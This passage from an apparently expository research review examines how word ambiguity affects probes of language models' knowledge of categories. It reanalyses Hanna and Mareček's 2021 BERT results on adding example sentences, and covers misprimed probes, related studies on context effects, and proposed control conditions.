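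Frequency could again be part of the explanation, but with the opposite effect. Rare words did worse than common ones in the BERT prompts but much better in the image test. There, again with OPT-30B, the score was 64.0% for words outside the 100,000 most frequent and 24.7% for the top 10,000. One-sense words tend to be rarer, so restricting a test to them could lower the score in one kind of test and raise it in another.

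Some conclusions carry over. Christiansen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models match the graph better. Scores trended upward with model size in 81% of their tests with one-sense words, 79% for words with two or three meanings and 77% for words with four or more. Testing only one-sense words would have overestimated the scores but led to the same conclusion about model size.

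### A check that only counts senses

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) kept ambiguous words and counted their senses to test whether ambiguity could explain the results. They compared more than 40 models with human judgments from the 1970s about 1,049 items in 34 categories. One finding was that models barely reflect how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, human typicality ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the similarity between the item's vector and the category's.

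Ambiguity could lower that correlation. The people who rated "orange" knew that the category was fruit, but the models got the word alone or in a neutral sentence such as "This is a ...". The vector for "orange" may therefore also reflect the color.

Shani and colleagues counted the WordNet senses of each item and found that most have one or two, with a few extreme cases such as "running" (52) and "saw" (28). They conclude that ambiguity can't account for the findings.

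The check is too weak to support that conclusion. It treats words with two senses as unambiguous, so "bat" would pass if it meant only the flying mammal and the piece of sports equipment. It omits 141 entries that aren't in WordNet. The highest sense counts probably include verb senses, such as those of "see" under "saw", which hardly matter when the word names a tool. Above all, Shani and colleagues report how many senses the items have but not whether the results change with that number. They could have recalculated the correlations for the one-sense items alone. If those correlations were just as weak, ambiguity would be an unlikely cause. They may well be just as weak, since most items have few senses.

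### The number of senses as a control

These studies point to an alternative to filtering: keep the polysemous words, record how many senses each has, and report the scores by that number. With enough words, the tester can also fit a regression such as

score = a + b · log₂(senses) + c · log₂(frequency) + an adjustment for part of speech.

For a one-sense word, the second term is zero because log₂(1) = 0. The coefficient b estimates how much the score changes each time the number of senses doubles, at equal frequency. If b is close to zero and the estimate is precise, ambiguity makes little difference on average. If b is clearly negative, the score for one-sense words overestimates the score for the rest of the vocabulary.

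Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Lexicography*, applied this kind of analysis to recent models. They gave each model a Japanese word without context, asked it to define every familiar sense, and measured recall, the share of reference senses the answer covered. Then they estimated how much of the variation in recall depended on whether the word had more than one sense, controlling for frequency and part of speech.

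| Model | Average recall | Variation explained by having several senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 1.1% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 86.4% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B | 66.4% | 22.4% |

Results on one-sense words would have been misleading for three of the four models. Part of the effect comes from the task, since a model has more senses to omit when a word has more of them. GPT-5.5 largely avoided omissions by listing many senses, an average of 2.6 per word compared with 1.7 in the reference. This probably lowered its precision somewhat, as 85.0% of its definitions matched a reference sense, compared with 90.5% for Claude.

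*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), a study of gender bias, controlled for the logarithm of each word's number of WordNet senses and found that this made no material difference to the result. Adding the control removes words without a WordNet entry, so the comparison had to allow for the change in the sample.

A regression can't fully separate ambiguity from frequency when the two rise together. Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the region that a word's BERT vectors occupy. Frequency alone explained 48% of the variation and the number of senses alone explained 45%, but together they explained only 58%. The overlap of 35 percentage points can't be attributed specifically to frequency or to the number of senses.

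The number of senses a dictionary lists is also a rough measure of ambiguity. Cevoli and colleagues cite three dictionaries that give the verb "make" 7, 24 and 35 meanings. A count gives rare senses the same weight as the main one, so a word with five listed senses may be almost unambiguous in practice.

A tester can judge whether the ambiguity matters in a particular question instead of counting senses. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) instructs a language model to mark a word as ambiguous only if the context leaves the sense open and the choice of sense would change the answer. "Bank" doesn't qualify in a question about opening an account. This is closer to what a tester needs, but it works only if the judgment is right. One example in the instructions marks "Java" as ambiguous in a question about the weather there, although the question can only be about the island.

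Before interpreting a drop in scores for ambiguous words, the tester also has to check how the answer key handles multiple senses. If each of a word's n senses is a separate item with the same prompt but a different correct answer, a model that gives the same answer every time can get at most 1/n of those items right. That limit alone would make a regression show a strong effect of ambiguity.

Even with a good key, the tester can't tell from the number of senses a word has which one the model used. To find out, the tester has to examine the answer or make the intended sense clear before asking.

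## Putting an example sentence before the question: the 2021 study and its reported drop

In 2021, Hanna and Mareček tried to specify the intended sense of an ambiguous word for BERT by putting an example sentence before the question. Cao and colleagues later cited a drop in accuracy of about 0.05 as a reason to look for another solution. The original results include this drop, but its size depends on how answers that repeat the target word are treated. A different kind of sentence raised accuracy in the 2021 study.

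### The words and the sentences

Hanna and Mareček took their words from Battig and Montague's 1969 lists of the members people name for a category such as fruit or crime. They kept only the categories whose names are a single unit in BERT's vocabulary, because BERT can fill a gap with only one unit. This left 863 words and 25 hypernyms. Almost anyone would know these words, so rare nouns such as "imaret" should matter less here than in the 2020 study. They tested bert-base-uncased, the smaller BERT model in a version that ignores capital letters.

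Ambiguity was only one reason for adding a sentence. Hanna and Mareček also suspected that a short question on its own gave BERT too little information and looked too different from its training text. They chose the sentences automatically, in three steps:

1. They looked up the target word in WordNet and took the first sense that had the expected answer among its hypernyms, at any level.
2. They took the first sentence in SemCor that used the word in that sense.
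3. They put this sentence before "A(n) x is a ...", where x is the target word, and had BERT fill the gap.

If the expected answer for "orange" is "color", the first step skips the fruit sense and selects the color sense, so the choice of sense depends on the expected answer. That is reasonable in a test, because the tester has to decide which sense to ask about and the expected answer is never part of BERT's input. But the procedure only works for words whose hypernym the tester already has, so it can't be used to find the hypernyms of new words.

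The second step takes whichever sentence comes first, which may do little to clarify the sense. The labels aren't perfect either. In *Disambiguating Noun Groupings with Respect to WordNet Senses*, Resnik put the disagreement between annotators at about 10% for an early version of SemCor.

Some words probably had no suitable sentence. WordNet doesn't list "boat" as a hypernym of "yacht", for example, so no sense of "yacht" passes the first step if "boat" is the expected answer. SemCor is also fairly small, and many everyday nouns may never appear in it. Hanna and Mareček don't say how many words lacked a sense or a sentence, or what they did with them. If they left these words out, the scores with and without a sentence cover different words, but if they kept them and asked the question without a sentence, the average understates the effect of adding one. For instance, if only half of the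 words had a sentence, an overall drop of 5 points would mean a drop of 10 points among those words.

### A drop of 5.1 points or of 0.6

Here too, BERT often answered with the target word itself. Hanna and Mareček didn't consider this strictly wrong, so they reported every score twice, once with the target word allowed as an answer and once with it removed from BERT's list. The table gives the share of words for which BERT's first answer was the expected one (P@1).

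| Text given to BERT | Target word allowed | Target word excluded |
|---|---|---|
| "A(n) x is a ..." alone | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| SemCor sentence first | 29.7% | 33.6% |
| Handwritten sentence first | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| "So is a(n) x′" added, where x′ is another word from the category | 51.7% | 57.4% |

The drop of 0.05 that Cao and colleagues cite matches the second column, where the SemCor sentences lowered the score by 5.1 points. In the first column, the sentences lowered it by only 0.6 points, or about five words out of 863.

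The columns differ because BERT repeated the target word more often with the bare question. Removing that word changes P@1 only where BERT had ranked it first and the expected answer second, which happened for 8.4% of the words with the bare question and 3.9% with a SemCor sentence. Allowing the target word therefore lowers the bare question's score more, which hides most of the harm done by adding a sentence. The second column probably measures BERT's knowledge better, since "an apple is an apple" doesn't show whether BERT associates apples with fruit.

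The other scores support the larger figure. Mean reciprocal rank gives each word 1 if the expected answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the top five, then averages over all words. Hanna and Mareček also used two scores based on WordNet, which accept the expected answer and any hypernym that WordNet lists for the word. The table shows all four scores, multiplied by 100.

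| Score | Allowed: question alone | Allowed: SemCor sentence | Excluded: question alone | Excluded: SemCor sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P@1, expected answer | 30.3 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 33.6 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 | 41.5 |
| P@1, any accepted hypernym | 36.2 | 33.0 | 46.6 | 40.3 |
| Share of top five answers that are accepted hypernyms | 22.0 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 17.7 |

The score falls by at least 0.6 points in all eight comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, since they all come from the same predictions, but they make it likely that the SemCor sentences lowered the score.

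It's less clear how far the result would hold for other words. Hanna and Mareček report no significance test. If the two scores came from separate random samples of 863 words, a difference of 5.1 points would be a little over two standard errors. But the words belong to 25 categories, averaging about 35 words each, and a prompt that suits a category badly can produce wrong answers for many of its words at once. Getting a whole average-sized category wrong would lower the score by 4 points, so changes in one or two categories could account for most of the drop.

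The drop is also small compared with the effect of wording. With no added sentence and the target word allowed, P@1 was 16.2% for "A(n) x is a type of ...", 30.3% for "A(n) x is a ...", 35.7% for "My favorite ... is a(n) x" and 48.3% for "a ..., such as a(n) x". Because of this sensitivity, *RaTE* (2023), a method for evaluating automatically built taxonomies, pools the answers to five groups of wordings, including the "favorite" one.

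Hanna and Mareček found that sentences chosen automatically from SemCor lowered the scores of one BERT model when placed before "A(n) x is a ...". They didn't try the sentences with any other model or wording, so their evidence is too narrow to support the claim by Cao and colleagues that example sentences harm the performance of models in general.

### Continuing the text instead of naming a category

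Hanna and Mareček read through the answers and found that BERT often gave words that could reasonably continue the text but weren't necessarily hypernyms. They don't give a figure. This behavior fits BERT's training, which was largely filling gaps in running text. Suppose the added sentence is "Every morning she left an apple on his desk". If the next sentence begins "An apple is a", "gift" or "sign" continues the story at least as well as "fruit".

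BERT did something similar without an added sentence. When the prompt was "a ..., such as" followed by the name of a city, it often predicted "few", as in "most cities, except for a few, such as Minneapolis". Hanna and Mareček also tested BERT on 1,500 words from a 2018 competition in finding hypernyms. It beat the unsupervised systems they compared it with, but "few" was among its top 15 predictions for 438 of the words. For 305 words, its top prediction with the "favorite" prompt was "word". "My favorite word is ..." is a good sentence, but it doesn't give the category.

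This kind of distraction can affect any word, but only ambiguous words can benefit from a clearer sense. An average over all 863 words combines the two effects. Suppose BERT misreads 20% of the words when given only the question, and the example sentences let it answer half of those correctly, a gain of 10 points. If the sentences also distract it on another 15% of the words, which it would otherwise have got right, the score falls by 5 points overall, even though the sentences helped with the ambiguous words.

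Hanna and Mareček don't give separate scores for one-sense and polysemous words, which would have helped to distinguish the two effects. The totals give a little indirect evidence. If the sentences had often moved BERT from one sense of a word to the intended one, the share of expected answers should have risen as they replaced other accepted hypernyms, for instance when "color" replaced "fruit". Instead, with the target word excluded, the expected answers fell from 38.7% to 33.6% and the other accepted hypernyms from 7.9% to 6.7%, so overall BERT replaced acceptable answers with unacceptable ones.

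### Sentences written by hand

Hanna and Mareček wrote one sentence by hand for each hypernym and used it for every word in that category. If x was a flower, for example, the text might be "A(n) x smells nice. A(n) x is a ...". These sentences raised P@1 by 12.2 points with the target word allowed and by 6.1 points with it excluded.

The researchers tried to keep strong hints at the answer out of the example sentences, but warned that some clues might remain. BERT wasn't trained on the test, so it couldn't learn which sentence went with which category. But it could have learned from ordinary text that flowers smell nice. If a sentence mentioned a nice smell, BERT might answer "flower" without having learned anything about the particular word.

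The totals are compatible with such hints, but also with successful disambiguation. With the target word excluded, expected answers rose by 6.1 points, but all accepted hypernyms together rose by only 1.6 points, from 46.6% to 48.2%. Most of the gain in expected answers was therefore offset by a fall in hypernyms that were acceptable but not expected. A hint could cause this by moving BERT from "plant" to "flower", and so could disambiguation, by moving it from "fruit" to "color".

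A simple check would be to put the wrong kind of word into the sentence. If BERT completed "A hammer smells nice. A hammer is a ..." with "flower", it would be getting the answer from the example sentence. A made-up word would also work. If BERT did nearly as well on made-up words as on real ones, its score would be little evidence that it knew the real ones.

Besides the hints, the two kinds of sentence differ in how closely they resemble the question. "An apple tastes good" is a short general statement about apples, and "An apple is a fruit" follows it naturally. A sentence from SemCor is usually part of a longer text and may concern one particular apple. The handwritten sentences may have worked better because they resembled the question, because they gave away the category, or both.

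### A second word that selects the sense

Hanna and Mareček's most accurate prompt added a second word from the same category, such as "purple" for "orange", instead of an example sentence. It took the form "A(n) x is a .... So is a(n) x′." Its accuracy was the 57.4% in the table, and the abstract gives this as "up to 57% accuracy".

The idea that related words can select each other's senses is much older than BERT. Resnik turned it into a method for WordNet, in which the similarity of two nouns depends on the most informative category they share:

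sim(w₁, w₂) = the largest value of −log Pr(c) among the categories c that include both words in some sense,

where Pr(c) is the share of nouns in a body of text that could belong to c. A broad category such as "person" has a high probability and therefore a low value, while a narrow one has a high value. "Doctor" and "man" share only "person", with a value of 2.97. "Doctor" and "nurse" share "health professional", with a value of 9.48. That category covers a physician but not someone with a Ph.D., and a hospital nurse but not a nanny, so it identifies the relevant sense of both words. In the same way, "orange" and "purple" share the category of colors, which leaves out the fruit.

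Kozareva, Hovy and Riloff (2009) also used this effect to collect hypernyms from the web. In *Learning and Evaluating the Content and Structure of a Term Taxonomy*, they searched for text of the form "... such as lions and tigers" and took the word before "such as" as a possible hypernym. They had found that "Ford", which could mean a person or a car, almost certainly meant a car in "cars such as Ford and ...".

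A poorly chosen second word can leave the sense open or select the wrong one. "Peach" wouldn't settle the sense of "orange", since both words can mean a fruit or a color. Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023), in *Seeking Clozure*, tested prompts such as "A(n) x or x′ is a ..." on the larger BERT model, using second words that BERT had generated. When the added word made the answer worse, ambiguity was a common reason. For example, a "fan" can be a person or an appliance, and the second word sometimes led BERT to the sense that wasn't in the answer key.

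An even bigger problem is that the second word can give the answer away. Hanna and Mareček drew this word, x′, from the words that shared the expected hypernym, so this prompt also relied on the answer key. A person who has never heard of a kea can complete "A kea is a .... So is a parrot." by thinking about parrots. BERT could do the same, and the tester would then wrongly credit it with knowing what a kea is.

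The 576 one-sense nouns from the 2020 study are a good test of this, because they have no other listed sense for a second word to rule out. Liu and colleagues included them among their six datasets. In one experiment, they took the second words from WordNet, choosing closely related words that shared a more general term with the target word. On the one-sense nouns, mean reciprocal rank rose from 42.6 to 65.4, and the share of words with the expected answer in the top ten rose from 66.8% to 84.6%. The second word probably helped mainly by pointing to the category, since selecting a sense can't explain much of that gain.

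On a dataset that Liu and colleagues describe as dominated by ambiguous and abstract words, the same method lowered mean reciprocal rank slightly, from 24.0 to 23.3. The second words may still have selected a sense, but one that the key didn't contain, as with "fan". Even so, a rise in accuracy after adding a second word is poor evidence that ambiguity was the problem.

Hanna and Mareček also tried a version that didn't use the answer key. They took x′ to be the word closest to x in FastText, which, like word2vec, uses fixed vectors. P@1 with the target word excluded was 47.2%, about 10 points below the version that used the key but 8.5 points above the bare question. A close neighbour can still hint at the category, and the tester can't control which sense it suggests. "Orange" has only one nearest neighbour, so the prompt is the same whether the expected answer is "fruit" or "color".

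Even without a second word, a model may answer correctly by association. Guerin and Chemla (2023), in *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, compared how probable "bird" was in "A robin is a ..." and in "A ... is a robin". It should be more probable in the first, since all robins are birds but not all birds are robins. BERT and similar models got this order wrong for about 45% of pairs on average across the tests. Adding another bird to the prompt would strengthen the association with "bird" without testing whether the model has the direction right.

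### Right answers marked as wrong

The usual P@1 counts only one hypernym per item as correct, which Hanna and Mareček recognised as a flaw. Their WordNet-based score counts more answers as correct, which makes a large difference for some prompts. The table gives both scores for the prompts without an example sentence, with the target word excluded.

| Prompt | Expected answer first | Any accepted hypernym first |
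|---|---|---|
| "A(n) x is a type of ..." | 31.4% | 43.0% |
| "A(n) x is a ..." | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| "a ..., such as a(n) x" | 50.3% | 57.6% |
| "My favorite ... is a(n) x" | 35.7% | 50.8% |
| "My favorite ... is either a(n) x or a(n) x′", x′ from FastText | 38.6% | 56.5% |
| Average of "is a", "is an" and "is a type of" | 38.2% | 53.0% |

The "favorite" prompt does worse than the bare question when only the expected answer counts as correct, but better when other hypernyms count too. Part of the reason is that the bare question always has "a" before the gap, which makes words that begin with a vowel, such as "animal" and "instrument", hard to produce. The "favorite" prompt has no article there, and averaging three wordings also gives these words a better chance.

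The WordNet-based score also has problems. WordNet divides senses very finely, and its hypernyms don't always match what people would accept. For example, it has no link from "yacht" to "boat". Hanna and Mareček therefore counted the expected answer as correct even if WordNet didn't list it. The score also accepts hypernyms from any sense of a word, so if the example sentence uses "orange" for the color and BERT answers "fruit", the answer still counts. This is fair to a model that gets only the question, but it doesn't show whether an example sentence led the model to the intended sense.

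Hanna and Mareček also checked by hand 100 of the answers marked wrong for "a ..., such as a(n) x" and judged 35% of them to be right, including "felony" for "embezzlement". If the same rate held for all the answers marked wrong, P@1 for this prompt would rise from 48.3% to about 66.4%. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be between about 62% and 72%. A similar check of the "favorite" prompt raised its estimated P@1 from 35.7% to 76%, which implies that more than 60% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable.

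However, some of those acceptable answers were very general. For medicine, the "favorite" prompt produced "thing", "subject" and "topic", which may reflect common phrases such as "my favorite thing" more than knowledge of medicine. The hand checks covered only the "such as" and "favorite" prompts, so they provide no corrected score for the SemCor sentences.

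## When added text misleads a model and when it helps

Hanna and Mareček put a sentence from SemCor before the question, which changed BERT's input but not the model, so BERT kept whatever it had learned about apples. If BERT predicts "fruit" for the question alone but "gift" after a sentence about an apple on a desk, the added sentence has interfered with an answer that BERT could otherwise give. The drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT lacks the knowledge.

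One could object that an answer so easily lost was never really knowledge. The strength of this objection depends on how the added text interferes, and several experiments from 2019 to 2021 are relevant to that question. They used BERT and similar models, which are now dated, but BERT is also the model in which the drop appeared.

### Words that attract the answer

The simplest explanation is that words in the added text compete with the right answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this on questions from LAMA, the set of factual probes that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues had published earlier that year. They kept only the questions that the larger BERT model answered correctly, then put a wrong word and a question mark in front of each. BERT completed "Birds can ..." with "fly", but "Talk? Birds can ..." with "talk".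 Kassner and Schütze called the added word a misprime, because psychologists use "priming" for the influence of one word on the response to the next.

The table shows the share of correct answers that BERT lost. The third column covers facts from the database Wikidata for which many subjects share an answer, and the last covers everyday knowledge.

| Text before "Munich is located in ..." | How they chose the word | 7,034 Wikidata facts | 146 everyday facts |
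|---|---|---|---|
| "Dinosaurs?" | at random | 22.1% | 52.1% |
| "Somalia?" | correct for another question of the same kind | 48.3% | 59.6% |
| "Prussia?" | a wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | 59.9% | 82.9% |
| "Prussia?" and 20 neutral sentences | as above | 41.2% | 70.6% |

The everyday facts include category membership, as in "A beagle is a type of ...". Adding "Pigeon?" to this prompt cut BERT's probability for "dog" from about 0.90 to 0.27, barely above the 0.25 for "pigeon".

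The test used only questions that BERT had already answered correctly, so its score could only fall. Some of the losses after a random word may just come from answers that BERT had given with low confidence. But on the Wikidata facts, a tempting word lowered the score far more than a random one did, so extra text alone doesn't explain most of the loss after a tempting word.

Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT matches its input to similar sentences from training more than it recalls knowledge, which is a stronger form of the objection above. The results also fit a milder reading, in which BERT does associate beagles with dogs but a competing word can outweigh the association.

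### Related words can help or distract

Nobody chooses an example sentence to mislead, and its words often have something to do with the right answer. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured the effect of such related words. They used 2,112 word triples from a priming experiment on people. Each had a target such as "pilot", a related word ("airplane") and an unrelated word ("table"). They replaced the target with a gap in a sentence such as "I want to become a ..." and put one of the other two words in front. Their measure was

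F = S(target after the unrelated word) − S(target after the related word),

where S, the surprisal, is −log₂ of the probability that BERT gives the target. A positive F means that the related word made the target more likely than the unrelated word did.

They also varied how strongly the sentence itself suggested an answer, which they call its constraint. They measured constraint as the highest probability that BERT gave to any word in the gap, averaged over two sizes of the model. Each triple came with one sentence at each of ten levels of constraint, plus a neutral sentence that fits almost any word.

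Related words helped most in the neutral sentence, and the benefit shrank as the constraint rose. In highly constraining sentences they often did harm. In "Dana was a young artist who spent many hours a day ...", BERT gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the unrelated word "champagne". After the related word "drawing", it gave "painting" only 0.10 and gave "drawing" itself a higher probability. The surprisals are 0.34 and 3.32, so F is −2.98. From the eighth constraint level upward, the smaller BERT model gave the target a higher probability with the related word than with either the unrelated word or no added word in fewer than half of the cases.

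The effect was usually larger when the related word was in a short sentence ("The next word is airplane") than when it stood alone. This makes it more plausible that words in a full example sentence also influence the answer.

If the pattern in these sentences also holds for questions about hypernyms, an example sentence should help most where BERT has low confidence in its answer and do the most harm where BERT already answers well. A tester could check this by sorting the words by BERT's confidence on the question without the example sentence.

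Ambiguity was a problem in this experiment too. For 72 targets, the sentence used the target word in a sense that didn't match the related word. Misra and colleagues looked for better sentences by hand and discarded 28 items for which they found none.

### Relevant and irrelevant passages

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, put whole passages before the LAMA questions. The table gives P@1 for the larger BERT model, averaged over the relations.

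| Passage added to the question | P@1 |
|---|---|
| none | 30.5% |
| a passage that belongs to another question of the same kind | 30.0% |
| text that another language model wrote in reply to the question | 29.0% |
| the first paragraph that a search system found in Wikipedia | 42.8% |
| the Wikipedia passage that LAMA supplies for the question | 63.6% |

Petroni and colleagues found that unrelated passages lowered BERT's score by only 0.5 points when a marker separated the passage from the question, but by 12.4 points when the two were run together as one block. BERT's training included pairs of passages with this marker between them, and one of its tasks was to predict whether the second passage followed the first. With the marker in place, BERT classified only 10% to 14% of the unrelated passages as belonging with the question, which may explain how it ignored them. RoBERTa's training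 had no such task, and unrelated passages lowered its score more.

The large gains came mostly from passages that contained the answer, so BERT only had to find it. An example sentence for "apple" will rarely contain the word "fruit", so passages without the answer are a better comparison. On the Wikidata facts, search results without the answer corrected BERT on 3.2% of the questions and misled it on 3.9%. Generated text without the answer corrected it on 2.5% and misled it on 6.2%. Only the passages that LAMA supplies corrected BERT more often than they misled it when the answer was missing (1.4% against 0.1%), and those passages nearly always contained the answer. Text on the right topic can therefore lower accuracy slightly even when it isn't meant to mislead.

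Hanna and Mareček don't mention putting a marker between the example sentence and the question. Without one, the example sentences may have lowered scores more than necessary. But a marker might not have helped much, because BERT classified at least 95% of the generated passages as related to the question, and those passages still lowered its score. It would probably also classify an example sentence as related, since the sentence shares the target word with the question.

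### Answering from the sentence alone

Added text can also raise a score for the wrong reason, if the model takes its answer from the sentence and pays little attention to the target word. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, looked for this in tests of word meaning by hiding part of the input. In one version they hid the target word, and in another they showed nothing else. They then calculated how much of the model's performance survived without the target word:

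context bias = (score without the target word − score with no input) / (full score − score with no input).

A context bias of 1 means that the target word added nothing. One of the tests, AM²iCo, asks whether an English word and a Chinese word have the same meaning in their two sentences. People scored 69% without the target words and 87.9% with them, while BERT scored 66% and 71%. The score with no input is 50%, so the context bias is 0.50 for people and 0.76 for BERT. BERT relied less on context in AM²iCo than in the other tests of this type, because AM²iCo's designers had added examples that penalise relying on context.

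In a similar English test, the model has to decide whether "breed" has the same meaning in "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "the breed of tulip". BERT correctly answered no. When the researchers replaced "breed" with "type", which means the same in both phrases, BERT still answered no. They tried 11 such replacements that changed the correct answer, and BERT's answer stayed the same in seven. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the scores.

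In the same study, models that linked medical and biological terms to database entries did slightly better with the term alone than with its sentence. For example, a model found the right entry for "Miltoniopsis", a genus of orchids, when given only the name, but chose the entry for "Miltonia" when given a sentence that also mentioned that genus.

These models were trained further on each test, so they could learn shortcuts that a prompted BERT had no chance to learn. But models can also neglect the target word when they are only prompted. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that masked models' predictions correlate strongly with their predictions for the same template without a target word. If the template alone largely determines the answer, an added sentence about something that smells nice could easily determine it too.

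### Adding a second word automatically

Hanna and Mareček's best prompt added a second word from the target word's category, which they chose with the help of the answer key. In their 2023 study of such anchored prompts, Liu and colleagues had BERT find the second word, or anchor, without the key:

1. They gave BERT eleven patterns such as "such as keas and ..." and collected its ten most likely words for each.
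2. They averaged each word's probability over the patterns that had produced it and kept the five best words.
3. They put each of these into prompts such as "A kea or parrot is a ..." and ranked the possible hypernyms by their average log probability.

The table shows how often BERT's top ten answers included the expected hypernym, using three wordings of the "is a" type. The last column gives the share of words whose best anchor came from a nearby category in WordNet.

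| Dataset | Without anchors | With anchors | Best anchor valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 42.4% | 47.2% | 66.0% |
| LEDS | 60.1% | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| CLSB | 67.5% | 70.5% | 51.2% |
| SHWARTZ (many names) | 12.8% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| The 576 one-sense nouns | 66.8% | 67.2% | 28.6% |
| EVAL (many ambiguous and abstract words) | 46.7% | 43.3% | 26.1% |

The three datasets with the best anchors gained the most, at 3 to 5 points. Anchors chosen from WordNet had raised the figure for the one-sense nouns by almost 18 points, so most of that gain disappeared when BERT supplied the anchors. Prompts of the form "... such as keas" gained nothing overall, perhaps because they already resemble the lists in which category names usually occur.

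Anchors worked well for some rare words. BERT's first three answers for "gannet", a seabird, were "computer", "net" and "network". With anchors such as "seal", "whale" and "penguin", the answers were "bird", "fish" and "dolphin". As with the kea and the parrot, much of the answer may have come from "penguin" rather than "gannet".

With anchors, accuracy fell on EVAL, where clearer senses should have helped most, but the answers became more consistent. The share of EVAL words for which BERT ranked the expected hypernym in its top ten under all three wordings rose from 23.7% to 28.3%. Extra text can thus make a model less sensitive to wording without making it more accurate.

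### Whether current models read the sense correctly

An example sentence is useful only if the model can work out the word's sense from it. The best current models do this well. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025), Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues gave GPT-4o sentences and a list of possible senses. GPT-4o scored 83.2, as Philippov and colleagues report, about the same as a specialised system at 83.0. On a sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert 91.25.

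By September 2026, the best score on a corrected version of the same test was GPT-5.5's 95.6%, mentioned earlier. Part of the rise comes from the corrections, since the same answers would have scored 91.8% with the labels that Meconi and colleagues used. Always choosing the most frequent sense scores 61.6%, so the models must be making good use of the sentence. When Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's finest distinctions into broader senses, the top score was 98.7%. A tester who asks for hypernyms mostly needs only these broader senses, such as "orange" as a fruit or as a color.

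These results are an upper limit, because the models chose from a list. A relation probe with an example sentence has no list, so the model has to identify the sense and then use it to answer a different question. Rare senses also remain harder, and reviews of this research in *Inspicio* (2026) and *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) report continuing errors on them. These errors matter because a tester most needs an example sentence when the model wouldn't choose the intended sense by default.

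Sentences in ordinary tests seldom contain words that suggest the wrong sense. Ballout, Dedert and colleagues (2024), in *FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!*, built a dataset, FOOL, to find out what happens when they do. It has 20 homonyms, each with two senses, and four sets of sentences:

- Set 1 has plain sentences, such as one about downloading an app from the Apple App Store.
- Set 2 adds an adjective that fits the sense, as in "the innovative Apple App Store".
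- Set 3 uses an adjective that fits the other sense, as in "the crisp Apple App Store".
- Set 4 has natural sentences with misleading words, such as "Holding an apple, I scrolled through news about rival tech companies."

Each model had to choose between the two senses. The scores are F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when a model misses a sense or wrongly assigns it.

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
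|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.907 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.790 | 0.687 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.786 | 0.725 |

A single misleading adjective lowered every model's score considerably. Set 3 is rather artificial, since people don't describe app stores as "crisp". Set 4 is closer to real text and shows a wide gap between small and large models. Scores tended to be lower for words with one dominant sense, such as "digit", and for words whose senses share a setting, such as "gum", since both senses refer to something in the mouth. "Java" caused little trouble because the island and the programming language are rarely mentioned together.

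Ballout and colleagues also tested BERT, whose larger version scored 0.874 on Set 3, slightly above GPT-4o. However, they compared BERT's vectors with those from labelled training sentences but gave GPT-4o only a prompt, so the higher score doesn't show that BERT is harder to mislead.

All of these models are at least two years old. The 2026 results suggest that newer models would do better on FOOL, but those results come from ordinary sentences. Added text also still appears to affect more than how a model reads a word. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that prose unrelated to the question can substantially change how much a model relies on memorised facts when they conflict with the prompt.

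None of these tests compares a question about a relation with and without an example sentence, so the evidence for the reported drop comes only from BERT. The drop may well not occur in the same form in a model trained to follow instructions. The tester can ask such a model to name the category of the word as the sentence uses it, which should make the model less likely to continue the story instead. But a good score at picking senses doesn't rule out the drop, because FOOL's models were nearly perfect on plain sentences and still made mistakes when other words in the sentence suggested a different sense.

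### Controls that would separate the explanations

A tester who compares only the bare question and the question with an example sentence can't tell why the score changes. The word "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, illustrates what else the test should include.

| Sentence before the question | Question | What the answer would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| none | "A crane is a ..." | which sense the model favours by default |
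| "The train to the coast was late again." | "A crane is a ..." | whether any extra text changes the answer |
| "The crane built its nest by the lake." | "A crane is a ..." | whether a sentence for the intended sense leads to "bird" |
| "The crane lifted steel beams onto the roof." | "A crane is a ..." | whether a sentence for the other sense leads to "machine" |
| "The flamingo lifted steel beams onto the roof." | "A flamingo is a ..." | whether the sentence leads to "machine" when the word has no such sense |

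The unrelated sentence should be as long as the example sentence, so that length can't explain a difference in accuracy. It also shouldn't contain a word that could fill the gap, since such words lowered accuracy much more than random ones in Kassner and Schütze's test. If an unrelated sentence lowers accuracy as much as an example sentence does, the drop isn't due to the example sentence's content. With BERT, the tester should run each condition with and without the marker between the sentence and the question.

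Adding an example sentence for the wrong sense of a word tests whether the model responds to the sense at all. If the model answers "bird" both after a sentence about a crane in its nest and after one about a crane lifting steel beams, the example sentence isn't selecting a sense, even if accuracy is high. An answer key that accepts both senses would hide this.

A model that switches from "bird" to "machine" may have recognised the other sense of "crane", or the steel beams may have suggested a machine regardless of the word. The flamingo sentence distinguishes these two causes in the same way as the sentence about the hammer that smells nice, because "flamingo" has no second sense.

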